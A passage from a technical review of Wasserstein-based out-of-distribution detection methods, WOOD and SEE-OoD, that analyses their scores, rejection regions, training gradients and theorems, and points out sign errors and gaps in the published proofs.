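Wang and colleagues compute the score with the Sinkhorn algorithm, an iterative method for a slightly smoothed version of the transport problem, instead of using these closed forms. One run takes $O(K^2)$ operations. The dynamic score needs only one run, but the binary score needs one for each class, for a total of $O(K^3)$. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, they measured 0.0307 seconds for the binary score and 0.0035 seconds for the dynamic one. They recommend the dynamic matrix when there are many classes.

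The measured ratio of about nine is what ten runs against one should give. But with the closed forms, finding the largest of $K$ numbers and adding up $K$ squares both take time proportional to $K$. The difference in time is negligible even for a thousand classes, so speed is no longer a reason to prefer the dynamic matrix.

The solver also led to a mistake in the paper. The gradient of $\sum_i M_{ik}p_i$ with respect to $p_i$ is just $M_{ik}$. The Sinkhorn algorithm returns a vector $v$ from which one can recover it, because for the single possible plan

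$$\frac{\log v_i}{\lambda}=M_{ik}+\frac{\log p_i}{\lambda}+\text{constant},$$

where a large $\lambda$ means little smoothing. The printed gradient formula has a minus sign in front of $\log v_i$, whereas Frogner and colleagues have a plus sign in theirs. A program that followed the printed version would train the classifier to be more confident on outliers. The experiments probably escaped this, since the code that Wang and colleagues published computes the distance with an existing library, geomloss, which can supply its own gradients.

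### The rejection region for three classes

With three classes, every probability vector is a point in a triangle. At each corner one class has probability 1, and the centre is the uniform vector.

The binary detector accepts a point if one class has a probability of at least $1-\eta$. For $\eta$ below 0.5, the accepted points form a triangle at each corner, and the rejection region is the hexagon between them. At $\eta = 0.5$ the three triangles meet at the midpoints of the sides, and above that the rejection region is an upside-down triangle that shrinks towards the centre as $\eta$ grows.

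The dynamic detector rejects a disc of radius $\sqrt{2/3-\eta}$ around the uniform vector. At $\eta=0.5$ the disc just touches the triangle's three sides. At lower thresholds it extends past them, so the detector accepts only the corners, each bounded by a curved edge.

The drawing below overlays the two regions, with a threshold of 0.39 for the binary score and 0.50 for the dynamic score. Each symbol represents one probability vector, with probabilities spaced in steps of 0.05. Both detectors reject the points marked # and accept the dots. Only the binary detector rejects the points marked B, and only the dynamic detector rejects those marked D.

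```
                   cat
                    .
                   . .
                  . . .
                 . . . .
                . . . . .
               . . . . . .
              . . . . . . .
             . . D D D D . .
            B # # # # # # # B
           B # # # # # # # # B
          B # # # # # # # # # B
         B # # # # # # # # # # B
        B # # # # # # # # # # # B
       . # # # # # # # # # # # # .
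      . . # # # # # # # # # # # . .
     . . D # # # # # # # # # # D . .
    . . . D # # # # # # # # # D . . .
   . . . . D # # # # # # # # D . . . .
  . . . . . D # # # # # # # D . . . . .
 . . . . . . . # # # # # # . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . . B B B B B . . . . . . . .
dog                                 truck
```

The points marked B lie on the sides of the triangle, where the classifier hesitates between two classes and rules out the third. At the points marked D, one class leads and the other two share the rest. So the two scores can rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders:

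| Class probabilities | Binary score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40, 0) | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| (0.62, 0.19, 0.19) | 0.38 | 0.543 |

The binary score depends only on the probability of the leading class, and it rates the first input as more unusual. The dynamic score also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, and it rates the second as more unusual. Neither ranking is clearly right. The classifier may split its probability between two classes because a familiar image is hard to label, which would favour the dynamic score, but an outlier can just as well resemble two known classes.

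Such reversals matter less when the classifier is confident. If the leading class has a probability of 0.99, the binary score is 0.01, and with ten classes the dynamic score must lie between 0.0198 and 0.0199. At scores this low, the dynamic score is nearly twice the binary score, so the two detectors reject almost the same inputs. A classifier that does well on familiar images often has its 95% threshold in this low range, which may be why Wang and colleagues found little difference between the matrices.

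### The loss and one training step

The training combines the usual classification loss with a reward for high scores on outliers:

$$\mathcal L=\frac{1}{N_{\text{in}}}\sum_{(x,y)\in\text{in}}-\log p_y(x)\;-\;\beta\,\frac{1}{N_{\text{out}}}\sum_{x'\in\text{outliers}}S(x').$$

The first term is cross-entropy, and the second subtracts the mean Wasserstein score of the observed outliers. Wang and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose 0.1, which gave good detection without harming classification. The classifier was a 100-layer DenseNet, a convolutional network in which each layer receives the outputs of earlier ones.

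Each training step uses 50 labelled in-distribution images and 10 randomly chosen outliers, which are marked as outliers but need no class labels. The network processes all 60 images together and outputs a probability vector for each. The algorithm then averages the cross-entropy over the 50 in-distribution images and the Wasserstein score over the 10 outliers, subtracts $\beta$ times the second average from the first, and adjusts the network's weights to lower the result.

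Suppose a three-class network gives an outlier the probabilities $(0.90,\,0.06,\,0.04)$. Its binary score is 0.10. The outlier term lowers the logit of the first class and raises the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The second logit therefore rises more than the third, so the output moves towards a tie between the first two classes before it evens out across all three.

At $\beta=0.1$, the outlier term has little influence on the total loss. With ten classes the score cannot exceed 0.9, so assigning equal probabilities to all classes for every outlier reduces the loss by only 0.09. A single familiar image whose correct class gets a probability of 1% adds $4.6/50=0.092$. This may explain how the classifier keeps its accuracy. It also means that when an outlier closely resembles a known class, the classification term usually outweighs the outlier term.

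### How strongly the training corrects a confident outlier

The loss has the same structure as outlier exposure, which also adds a term for observed outliers to cross-entropy. Hendrycks and colleagues add no outlier class, although Wang and colleagues inaccurately present outlier exposure as one of the methods that force all outliers into a single class. The outlier exposure term is the cross-entropy from the softmax output to the uniform vector, and it is lowest at the same output that maximises both WOOD scores. The methods are even more similar with the dynamic matrix, because raising that score is the same as reducing the squared distance to the uniform vector. They differ in how strongly they correct an outlier whose softmax output is still far from uniform.

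The following comparison of gradients is an original derivation from the published formulas and appears in neither paper. The derivative of one softmax probability with respect to a logit is

$$\frac{\partial p_i}{\partial z_j}=p_i(\delta_{ij}-p_j),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. Let $p$ now stand for the largest probability and $z$ for its logit. Then

$$\left|\frac{\partial S_{\text{bin}}}{\partial z}\right|=p(1-p),\qquad \left|\frac{\partial S_{\text{dyn}}}{\partial z}\right|=2p\Big(p-\sum_i p_i^2\Big),\qquad \left|\frac{\partial L_{\text{OE}}}{\partial z}\right|=p-\frac1K,$$

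where $L_{\text{OE}}$ is the outlier term of outlier exposure. As $p$ approaches 1, the first two go to zero and the third approaches $1-1/K$. With ten classes, and the remaining probability spread evenly, the values are:

| Largest probability | Binary WOOD | Dynamic WOOD | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0196 | 0.89 |
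| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.90 |

So WOOD barely corrects the outliers that the classifier is most confident about, which most need correcting. The loss weights widen the gap between its gradient and that of outlier exposure, because WOOD's weight $\beta$ is 0.1 and outlier exposure used 0.5 for images. When an outlier's highest class probability is 0.99, the weighted gradient of outlier exposure is about 450 times that of binary WOOD.

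How much this matters depends on when outliers enter the training. A new network usually starts with nearly uniform probabilities, and WOOD trains on outliers alongside the familiar images, so it can prevent confident predictions on most outliers from the start. This loss would have much more difficulty correcting a finished classifier that already gives one class a probability of 0.9999 on an outlier. It would have the same difficulty if the network became confident about an outlier during training because the outlier shares features with a known class.

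Research on wrongly labelled training data has studied the same gradient. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the mean absolute error (MAE) loss as one minus the probability of the labelled class, which is also the binary transport cost to that label. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) points out that the gradient of cross-entropy contains a factor $1/p_y$, which gives extra weight to examples the network gets badly wrong. MAE lacks this factor, and the paper concludes that MAE treats every example equally. *IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) disputes this in its subtitle and measures an example's weight by the gradient at the logits. The derivative for the labelled class is again $p_y(1-p_y)$ there, so MAE gives little weight to any example whose labelled class has a probability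 near 0 or 1. *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* (Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) still describes MAE as robust but hard to optimise.

A weak gradient is often an advantage when some labels are wrong, because an example that contradicts a confident prediction may be mislabelled. WOOD might benefit similarly if some familiar images had slipped into the outlier set. If the set contained a cat photograph that the classifier confidently recognised as a cat, it would hardly affect WOOD's training, while outlier exposure would keep pushing the predicted probabilities for that photograph towards the uniform vector. Wang and colleagues did not test this.

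Near the uniform vector, the binary score has the opposite problem. With ten equal probabilities, its gradient is still 0.09, while the gradients of the dynamic score and outlier exposure are zero. The binary score has a sharp peak there because every class ties for the largest probability. Wang and colleagues prove that one can take the gradient through the minimum over classes, but only if all the distances differ, and at the uniform vector they are all equal. In practice, a training step overshoots slightly and another class becomes the most probable, which should do little harm to detection.

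### What the learning bound covers

Wang and colleagues also prove a bound on how much worse the trained classifier can be than the best one in its class, measured by the expected WOOD loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference is at most

$$\frac{4\sqrt2}{m}\mathcal R_{N_{\text{in}}}+2\sqrt{\frac{(1-m)^2\log(1/\delta)}{2N_{\text{in}}m^2}}+\beta\left(16\,\alpha_M\mathcal R_{N_{\text{out}}}+2\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_M^2\log(1/\delta)}{2N_{\text{out}}}}\right).$$

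$\mathcal R_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the networks under consideration can match random plus and minus signs on $N$ inputs. It typically shrinks as $N$ grows. $\alpha_M$ is the largest entry of the cost matrix, and $m$ is the smallest probability the classifier predicts for any class on the in-distribution inputs. The first two terms come from classification, and the part in brackets comes from the outliers.

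The bound assumes that the observed outliers are independent draws from some distribution, and it compares losses only on that distribution. If the observed outliers are all photographs of house numbers, the bound gives no guarantee for medical scans or any other kind of outlier. Even for the same kind of outlier, the bound is loose when the sample is small. With 100 outliers, $\delta=0.05$ and the binary matrix, the last square-root term allows a discrepancy of 0.24 in the mean score, which cannot exceed 0.9 with ten classes. Song and colleagues give overfitting to a small set of observed outliers as a main reason for adding a generator.

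The classification part of the bound becomes looser as the classifier improves. Minimizing cross-entropy pushes the network to put all its probability on the correct class, so the smallest predicted probability $m$ tends towards zero. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is 1.1 for $m=0.01$ and 109 for $m=0.0001$. A bound of 109 is useless, because a classifier that gives all ten classes the same probability has a cross-entropy of only 2.3.

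Part of this looseness is avoidable. The proof bounds the cross-entropy of a single example by $1/m-1$, but the cross-entropy can never exceed $\log(1/m)$. Using this tighter bound reduces the second term for $m=0.0001$ from 109 to 0.10. The factor $1/m$ in the first term would remain, because it comes from the slope of the logarithm near zero.

The proof also has gaps. It takes $m$ from the trained classifier's predictions on the training images, but the argument compares all networks in the class and swaps in new images, so it needs a lower bound that holds for all these networks and images. Restricting the class to networks whose probabilities never fall below a fixed $m$ could repair this. The proof also seems to lack a factor for the number of classes. Much of the argument comes from Frogner and colleagues, who add up the complexities of the $K$ outputs and get a bound with a factor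 $K$. Wang and colleagues instead apply a lemma for single-output functions to a network with $K$ outputs. Finally, they combine two statements that each hold with probability $1-\delta$, which guarantees only that both hold with probability at least $1-2\delta$.

The theorem also assumes that training finds the lowest possible training loss, which no one can guarantee for a deep network. These gaps do not show that WOOD fails. The theorem offers a standard argument that more data should help with the kinds of outlier already in the training set.

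### When the cost matrix would matter

Both of WOOD's matrices treat all classes alike. A matrix that encoded information about the classes would change the weights in the sum $\sum_i M_{ik}p_i$, and therefore the shape of the rejection region. It would still not need a solver, because there would be only one transport plan to each one-hot vector.

With the earlier costs of 1 between cat and dog and 3 between either animal and truck, an output split between cat and dog, $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$, scores 0.5, and one split between cat and truck, $(0.5,\,0,\,0.5)$, scores 1.5. Both of WOOD's scores give 0.5 in each case. The informative matrix seems to distinguish the two cases sensibly, because many photographs of real animals are hard to tell apart, but an image that looks half like a cat and half like a truck is probably something else.

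With the same matrix, the score is highest at about $(0.27,\,0.27,\,0.45)$, where it is 1.64, rather than at the uniform vector, where it is 1.33. A classifier trained to raise this score on outliers would therefore learn to give truck a probability of 45%, because truck is the class farthest from the others. Using the matrix only at test time, after training with outlier exposure, would avoid this problem.

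Several classification experiments suggest that informative costs help, though none of them tested outlier rejection. Frogner and colleagues trained digit classifiers with a cost of $|i-j|^p$ for confusing digit $i$ with digit $j$. With $p$ near zero, where all mistakes have about the same cost, the correct digit got nearly all the probability. With larger $p$, the predictions spread to neighbouring digits. They also predicted tags for Flickr photographs, using 1,000 possible tags and costs based on how similar the words are in meaning. Combining the Wasserstein loss with the usual loss produced tags closer in meaning to the users' own than the usual loss did alone. *Conservative Wasserstein Training for Pose Estimation* (2019) uses costs between poses that are either fixed in advance or learned from the network's features. *Embedding Semantic Hierarchy in Discrete Optimal Transport for Risk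 Minimization* (2021) takes its costs from a hierarchy of classes.

The choice of transport plan matters only when the target covers several classes. The Flickr photographs have several correct tags each, so there are many ways to match a prediction to them. *Reinforced Wasserstein Training for Severity-Aware Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2020) makes the same point about smoothed labels, which give some probability to classes other than the correct one. A detector could use targets like these by replacing each one-hot vector with the average prediction for that class. If the average prediction for pictures of cats is $(0.8,\,0.2,\,0)$, the distance to that vector depends on both the costs and the choice of plan, so Sinkhorn's algorithm would be useful.

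*Out-of-Distribution Segmentation via Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty* (Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that looks for unknown objects in street scenes, pixel by pixel. The network estimates an amount of evidence for each class, and low total evidence indicates an unfamiliar object. Brosch and colleagues argue that the Wasserstein loss respects the geometry of the space of probabilities, but they assign the same cost to every move between classes. The loss therefore reduces to one minus the probability of the correct class, as with MAE, so the experiment cannot show whether informative costs help.

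Brosch and colleagues compare this loss with squared error, which in their version also includes a variance term. On LostAndFound, a set of road scenes with small obstacles, the area under the precision-recall curve was 47.5% for the Wasserstein loss alone and 25.7% for squared error alone. On the more varied RoadObstacle21, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%, far below the 28.4% of plain softmax entropy. They warn that the Wasserstein loss can converge slowly or have unstable gradients, and they add some squared error to stabilise early training. Adding it with a weight of 0.40 raised the RoadObstacle21 result from 4.1% to 30.7%. The problem resembles the one with MAE, although their network has no softmax, so the factor $p(1-p)$ does not carry over exactly.

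## SEE-OoD: adding a generator to the Wasserstein score

WOOD corrects the classifier only at the outliers in its training set. With thousands of varied outliers, the correction may spread to the space between them, but with only a handful, the network can learn to assign low confidence only close to those images and stay confident everywhere else. A factory that sorts known defects, for example, may have a few pictures of one new defect and none of the next. SEE-OoD (Supervised Exploration for Enhanced Out-of-Distribution Detection) addresses this problem.

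Wang and colleagues had already suggested that adversarial training could supply outliers when real ones are hard to collect. Song and colleagues do this by training a generator alongside the classifier. They considered simpler methods inadequate because rotating or distorting the observed outliers adds variety but may still cover the OOD space poorly, and generators that use only the features of familiar data can produce unrealistic outliers when familiar and OOD inputs overlap in those features. In SEE-OoD, the observed outliers guide the generator, which is why the exploration is called "supervised".

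### Two networks and one score

The discriminator $D$ is the classifier itself. It receives an image and returns $K$ class probabilities, with no separate output for "real" or "generated". The generator $G$ receives a vector $z$ of Gaussian noise and returns an image. Both networks train on the binary Wasserstein score $S$, which is one minus the largest class probability. The full objective is

$$\min_D\max_G\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{in}}\big[-\log D_y(x)\big]-\beta_{\text{OoD}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{outliers}}\big[S(D(x))\big]+\beta_z\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[S(D(G(z)))\big].$$

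The first two terms are WOOD's loss. The third is the mean score of the generated images. With $\beta_z=0$ the generator has no effect on the discriminator, and SEE-OoD becomes binary WOOD.

The last two terms have the form of a Wasserstein GAN, with the score as the critic and the observed outliers in place of the real data. Unlike in a Wasserstein GAN, however, nothing in the algorithm limits how fast the score can change from one image to the next. Only its range is limited, from 0 to $1-1/K$. If the two terms have equal weights, the discriminator is unrestricted and familiar images do not constrain the score, the largest possible difference in mean score is $1-1/K$ times the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of inputs. That distance is 1 for any two distributions that do not overlap, however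 close they are, so the comparison of observed with generated outliers lacks the main advantage of the Wasserstein distance between images.

Song and colleagues see no reason to use unequal costs in the cost matrix for standard image datasets. They suggest that for traffic signs, an engineer might assign a lower cost to confusing "crosswalk ahead" with "stop sign ahead" than to confusing it with "highway". But with unequal costs, the score may no longer peak at the uniform vector, so their theorems would need a different target.

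### One round of training

Each round begins with $n_d$ updates of the discriminator. For each update, the algorithm draws three batches, typically of 64 labelled familiar images, 32 observed outliers and 64 noise vectors. The generator turns the noise into images, and the discriminator computes class probabilities for all three groups of images. The algorithm then changes the discriminator's weights to reduce the full objective. When outliers are scarce, the batch sizes drop to 50, 10 and 50, and if there are too few outliers to fill a batch, every update uses them all.

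The algorithm then updates the generator $n_g$ times. In each update, it draws fresh noise, generates images, computes their scores and changes the generator's weights to raise the mean score, while keeping the discriminator's weights fixed. The generator never receives an observed outlier. It learns about outliers only through the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change a generated image to raise its score.

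After training, the detector consists of the discriminator and a threshold on its score, as in WOOD. The generator plays no part in testing.

### What the updates do to a generated image

Suppose a three-class discriminator gives a generated image the probabilities $(0.60,\,0.25,\,0.15)$, for a score of 0.40. The generator's update changes the generator's weights so that similar noise produces images with higher scores. The discriminator minimises an objective that adds the score of generated images, so its update lowers that score by raising the leading probability. With a weight of 1 on this term and a step size of 1 on the logits, the score falls from 0.40 to 0.32. For an observed outlier with the same probabilities, the discriminator's update with the same weight and step size raises the score to 0.49.

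The printed formula therefore trains the discriminator to accept generated images and reject observed outliers. This does not match Song and colleagues' descriptions. In their abstract, the discriminator uses both observed and synthesized samples to detect outliers, and in their account of the simulation, it learns to "project more regions, that the generator has explored, to high Wasserstein scores". The plus sign in the formula also appears in the algorithm, so it is not an isolated misprint.

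A version in an appendix does match the description. To fit SEE-OoD into a general theorem, Song and colleagues replace the generated term with $\beta_z\lVert\mathbf 1-D(x)\rVert_\infty$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. This equals $\beta_z$ times one minus the smallest class probability, which is $0.67\beta_z$ at the uniform vector, $0.85\beta_z$ for the image above and $\beta_z$ at a one-hot vector. Minimising it pushes the discriminator's outputs for generated images towards the uniform vector, which raises their scores. Song and colleagues write that this choice recovers the original objective, but it has the opposite effect on the discriminator.

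Code could show which sign the experiments used, but the SEE-OoD paper does not link to any, and there appears to be no public implementation. The code Wang and colleagues released for WOOD has one script for each cost matrix and no generator.

The choice of signs determines what kind of method SEE-OoD is:

| Version | Generator moves its images towards | Discriminator's update on those images | Likely effect |
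|---|---|---|---|
| Printed objective | high scores | lowers their scores | the generator is drawn to the observed outliers, where another term keeps scores high |
| Discriminator's sign reversed | high scores | raises their scores | the networks reinforce each other, mostly where scores are already high |
| Both signs reversed | low scores | raises their scores | the generator finds inputs the detector wrongly accepts, but may also reproduce familiar images |

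The third version resembles OCSDF, the signed-distance detector described earlier.

Song and colleagues fairly point out, in favour of the printed version, that the generator and discriminator interact only through the score, and that very different images can have the same score. A generated image can therefore score as high as an observed outlier without looking like it. But for this to enlarge the rejection region, the discriminator must keep the score high where the generator has produced images. Its update on generated images instead lowers the score.

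### The two-dimensional simulation

The clearest evidence for a larger rejection region is a small simulation. Song and colleagues drew familiar points from three Gaussian clusters, one for each class, centred at $(4,3)$, $(3,5)$ and $(3,1)$. They drew outliers from a fourth cluster centred at $(1.5,6)$. All four clusters had a standard deviation of 0.3 in each direction. The training set had 1,000 points from each familiar cluster but only two outliers, while the test set had 1,000 points from each of the four clusters.

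The discriminator had one hidden layer of 128 ReLU units, as did the WOOD classifier. The generator had a matching design and received two noise values. Song and colleagues tried one setting meant to favour the discriminator and another meant to favour the generator:

| | WOOD | SEE-OoD, setting I | SEE-OoD, setting II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of observed outliers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of generated points | none | 0.001 | 100 |
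| Discriminator updates per round | no rounds | 2 | 1 |
| Generator updates per round | none | 1 | 3 |
| Learning rate of the classifier | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate of the generator | none | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| Final generated points | none | near the observed outliers | far from the observed outliers |
| Rejection region at 95% TNR | around the outliers | larger than WOOD's, around the outliers | larger than WOOD's |
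| Test outliers rejected | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In setting I, high scores appear only near the training outliers, but over a wider area than with WOOD. Song and colleagues interpret this as WOOD with extra data around each outlier. In setting II, the generated points end up far from the outliers. Song and colleagues stress that the plot shows only the generator's final state and that the generator produced other points earlier in training.

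The perfect detection rates are weak evidence for the method, because the task is easy. The outliers' centre is 1.80 units, or six standard deviations, from the nearest familiar centre. A straight line between those two clusters, two standard deviations from the familiar centre and four from the outliers' centre, would reject fewer than 1% of the familiar points and miss about one outlier in 30,000.

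The size of the region is more informative. The smallest region containing 95% of the familiar points is three discs of radius about 0.73, one around each centre, with a total area of about 5.1. An ideal detector for unknown kinds of outlier would accept only points in these discs. Song and colleagues could have measured how close each detector came to this ideal, but they show the regions as coloured maps and give no areas.

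The comparison also changes the learning rate, which was ten times as high for the WOOD classifier as for either SEE-OoD discriminator. This may have affected how the classifier's confidence spread into empty parts of the plane. The difference matters most in setting I, where the generated points have a thousandth of the weight of the observed outliers. The SEE-OoD detector in that setting is nearly WOOD with a lower learning rate, so it is hard to attribute the larger region to the generator.

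Setting II is harder to reconcile with the printed objective. With a weight of 100, the discriminator's update should strongly lower the score wherever the generator places its points, which on its own would shrink the rejection region. The experiment may have used the opposite sign, or lowering the score at those points may have raised it elsewhere, because all inputs share the same network parameters.

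A lower threshold can also enlarge the rejected region. If the 95th percentile of the familiar scores is 0.02, the detector rejects every point whose leading class has a probability below 98%. If further training lowers that percentile to 0.001, it rejects every point below 99.9%, so the region can grow even if no score has risen. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues report that the scores in the rejected region were higher too.

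### The same settings on real images

Song and colleagues warn that the simulation is only a guide to intuition. On real datasets, they write, the balance between the networks is hard to control through the settings, and the best settings often depend on the dataset. A larger weight on the observed outliers does not necessarily make the discriminator dominant. They also considered the space of possible settings too large to search systematically.

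All the image experiments used $\beta_{\text{OoD}}=0.1$, $\beta_z=0.001$ and one update of each network per round. More updates sometimes helped slightly but made training much slower.

At this weight, the generated images have little direct influence on the discriminator. The binary score's gradient at the leading logit, $p(1-p)$, never exceeds 0.25, so after weighting the whole generated batch contributes at most 0.00025. By comparison, a single familiar image in a batch of 64 contributes about 0.0003 even when the classifier already gives the correct class a probability of 98%. The generator might still matter if its small gradients all pointed in the same direction for thousands of steps. Setting $\beta_z$ to zero and keeping everything else the same would test this. The WOOD results that Song and colleagues report cannot replace this test, because WOOD kept its own batch sizes, optimiser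 settings and length of training.

Despite their caveat, Song and colleagues write that SEE-OoD is "guaranteed to explore OoD spaces and improve OoD detection performance", whatever equilibrium it reaches. None of their theorems proves this, and their results include exceptions. For instance, when the training data included four outliers from just one of two unfamiliar clothing classes, SEE-OoD rejected 15.1% of the OOD images at 99% TNR, compared with 26.2% for WOOD.

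### Theorem 1 and a generator that repeats itself

Theorem 1 concerns a discriminator whose weights are fixed. It states that the samples of the best possible generator have a mean score at least as high as that of the OOD data:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[S(D(G^\star(z)))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{out}}\big[S(D(x))\big].$$

This holds because an unrestricted generator can produce whichever input has the highest score, and the highest score cannot be lower than an average. The theorem does not require the generator to explore varied inputs. If one image has the highest score, a generator that returns it for every noise vector satisfies the theorem.

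### Testing Theorem 2

Theorem 2 describes the solution of the full min-max problem when both networks can represent any function. The discriminator gives each familiar input a one-hot vector for its correct class and each OOD input the uniform vector. The generator produces only inputs to which the discriminator also gives the uniform vector. If this held in general, the detector would be perfect on the kind of outlier it had trained on.

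Given the optimal discriminator, the best generated samples have the maximum score, $1-1/K$. The proof substitutes this value for the third term and treats it as a constant, so minimising over $D$ involves only WOOD's loss. But the third term is not constant, because the highest score the generator can reach depends on the discriminator.

The following check is an original derivation from the published objective and does not appear in the paper. It keeps the theorem's assumptions that both networks can be any function and that familiar and OOD inputs do not overlap. Let $t$ be the highest score that a discriminator gives to any input. The best generator produces inputs with this score, so the discriminator has to minimise

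$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[-\log D_y(x)\big]-\beta_{\text{OoD}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[S(D(x))\big]+\beta_z\,t.$$

The cross-entropy can be zero, because the discriminator can classify every familiar input with certainty. The mean score of the outliers cannot exceed $t$, and the loss is lowest when it equals $t$. What remains is

$$(\beta_z-\beta_{\text{OoD}})\,t,\qquad 0\le t\le 1-\frac1K.$$

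If $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ is larger than $\beta_z$, the coefficient of $t$ is negative, so the best $t$ is its largest value, $1-1/K$, and the theorem's solution is correct. If $\beta_z$ is larger, the best $t$ is zero, so the discriminator makes fully confident predictions for every input, including the outliers. If the weights are equal, every $t$ gives the same loss.

| Experiment | $\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ | $\beta_z$ | $\beta_z-\beta_{\text{OoD}}$ | Best highest score $t$ |
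|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, setting I | 1 | 0.001 | −0.999 | 2/3 |
| Simulation, setting II | 1 | 100 | 99 | 0 |
| Image experiments | 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.099 | $1-1/K$ |

Setting II is a counterexample to the theorem as stated. The theorem's solution has a loss of $99\times\tfrac23=66$ there, but a discriminator that is certain everywhere has a loss of 0. The theorem needs the condition $\beta_{\text{OoD}}>\beta_z$, or $\beta_{\text{OoD}}\ge\beta_z$ if its solution only has to be one of several optima. The image experiments meet this condition.

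A second calculation gives the same condition. Suppose that neither network can improve while the other stays fixed, and that the highest score is above zero. Let $g(x)$ be the density of the generated samples and $q(x)$ that of the outliers. Away from the familiar data, an input $x$ adds

$$\big(\beta_z\,g(x)-\beta_{\text{OoD}}\,q(x)\big)\,S(D(x))$$

to the discriminator's loss. The discriminator can keep a high score at $x$ only if $\beta_z g(x)\le\beta_{\text{OoD}}q(x)$, because otherwise lowering the score would reduce the loss. The generator places all its samples where the score is highest, so this inequality must hold at all of them. Integrating over those inputs gives $\beta_z\le\beta_{\text{OoD}}$.

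The inequality also limits how far the generator can explore. Where $q(x)$ is zero, $g(x)$ must be zero too, so at such an equilibrium the generator produces nothing outside the distribution of the observed outliers. It may cover only part of that distribution. With the weights used in the image experiments, $g$ can be up to 100 times $q$, so the generator could concentrate on 1% of the outliers. The generator can explore beyond the observed kind of outlier only before training settles, or because the networks cannot reach the ideal solution.

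Unlike the discriminators in the theorem, real networks have outputs that change continuously, so they cannot jump from certainty about one class to certainty about another. Along any path between two familiar clusters, the leading class has to change, and two classes tie where it does. The leading probability there is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.5. The lowest possible $t$ for a continuous discriminator is therefore 0.5, and the loss in setting II would be 49.5, still well below 66. Outliers with a score of 0.5 would remain easy to separate from familiar points with scores near zero. So setting II contradicts the theorem but does not rule out the perfect detection rate in the simulation.

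### What the optimum leaves undecided

Even with suitable weights, the optimum does not determine the rejection region, because the objective has terms only for familiar inputs, observed outliers and generated samples. Two discriminators can give the same scores on the data and different scores everywhere else. For example, one might give high scores only to inputs from the outlier distribution, while another gives them to everything except familiar inputs. With eight classes and the weights of the image experiments, both reach the lowest possible loss, $-0.099\times0.875=-0.087$.

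WOOD's loss has the same optimal classifiers when $\beta_{\text{OoD}}>\beta_z$. They output one-hot vectors on familiar inputs and uniform vectors on outliers, and their outputs on all other inputs are unconstrained. Theorem 2 therefore gives no reason to expect a larger rejection region from SEE-OoD than from WOOD. If the region is larger, the cause must be the training process: which samples the generator happened to produce, how they changed the shared weights, and how the architecture extends those changes to other inputs. The critic of a Wasserstein GAN has the same weakness.

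The gap between the theorem and the experiment is even wider with few outliers. The theorem's optimum is for the whole distribution of OOD data, but the second term in the simulation contains only two points, so the training objective requires a uniform output only at those two points.

### The separation result

The second part of Theorem 2 gives a minimum distance between generated and familiar inputs. It assumes the discriminator's slope never exceeds $\alpha$, so moving an input by distance $r$ changes the vector of class probabilities by at most $\alpha r$.

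Take a generated input $x_g$ with the uniform vector and a familiar input $x$ with a one-hot vector. Their scores are $1-1/K$ and 0. A score changes by no more than the probability vector does, so

$$1-\frac1K\ \le\ \lVert D(x_g)-D(x)\rVert\ \le\ \alpha\,\lVert x_g-x\rVert,\qquad\text{hence}\qquad \lVert x_g-x\rVert\ \ge\ \frac1\alpha\Big(1-\frac1K\Big).$$

So at the optimum, no generated sample can coincide with a familiar input. Song and colleagues present this as an advantage over earlier outlier generators, whose samples may harm classification by overlapping with the familiar data.

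The argument can give a slightly larger minimum distance between the inputs. The straight-line distance between the uniform vector and a one-hot vector is $\sqrt{1-1/K}$, so the inputs must be at least $\sqrt{1-1/K}/\alpha$ apart. For three classes, this raises the minimum from $0.67/\alpha$ to $0.82/\alpha$.

How much protection this offers depends on $\alpha$. Deep classifiers can be very sensitive to small changes, and the SEE-OoD algorithm has no step that limits the slope. If $\alpha$ were 100 and there were ten classes, the original bound would be 0.009. With pixel values between 0 and 1, changing a single pixel by three of its 255 brightness steps moves an image farther than that. A person would see no difference between the changed image and the familiar one, but the changed image would count as separate under the theorem.

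This argument doesn't depend on the generator, because the same distance separates familiar inputs from any input that receives the uniform vector, whether an observed outlier or a random image. The result also applies only at the optimum. During training, the discriminator may still give uncertain predictions for some familiar images, which would then have high scores. The generator's update could move samples towards these images because it contains no penalty for resembling familiar data.

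### Theorem 3 and the number of outliers

Theorem 3 asks how far the loss on a finite sample can be from the loss on the full distributions. It adapts a known result about GANs and keeps the generator fixed. Let the discriminator have $d$ adjustable weights, and let $L$ limit how fast its output changes with them. Each of the three terms applies its own function to the discriminator's output. This function takes values between $l_i$ and $u_i$ and has a slope of at most $L_i$. If the sample contains at least

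$$m\ \ge\ \max_i\ \frac{C\,d\,(u_i-l_i)^2\,\log(L\,L_i\,d/\epsilon)}{\epsilon^2}$$

draws from *each* of the three distributions, where $C$ is an unspecified constant, then with probability at least $1-e^{-d}$ the lowest loss on the sample differs from the lowest loss on the full distributions by at most $\epsilon$.

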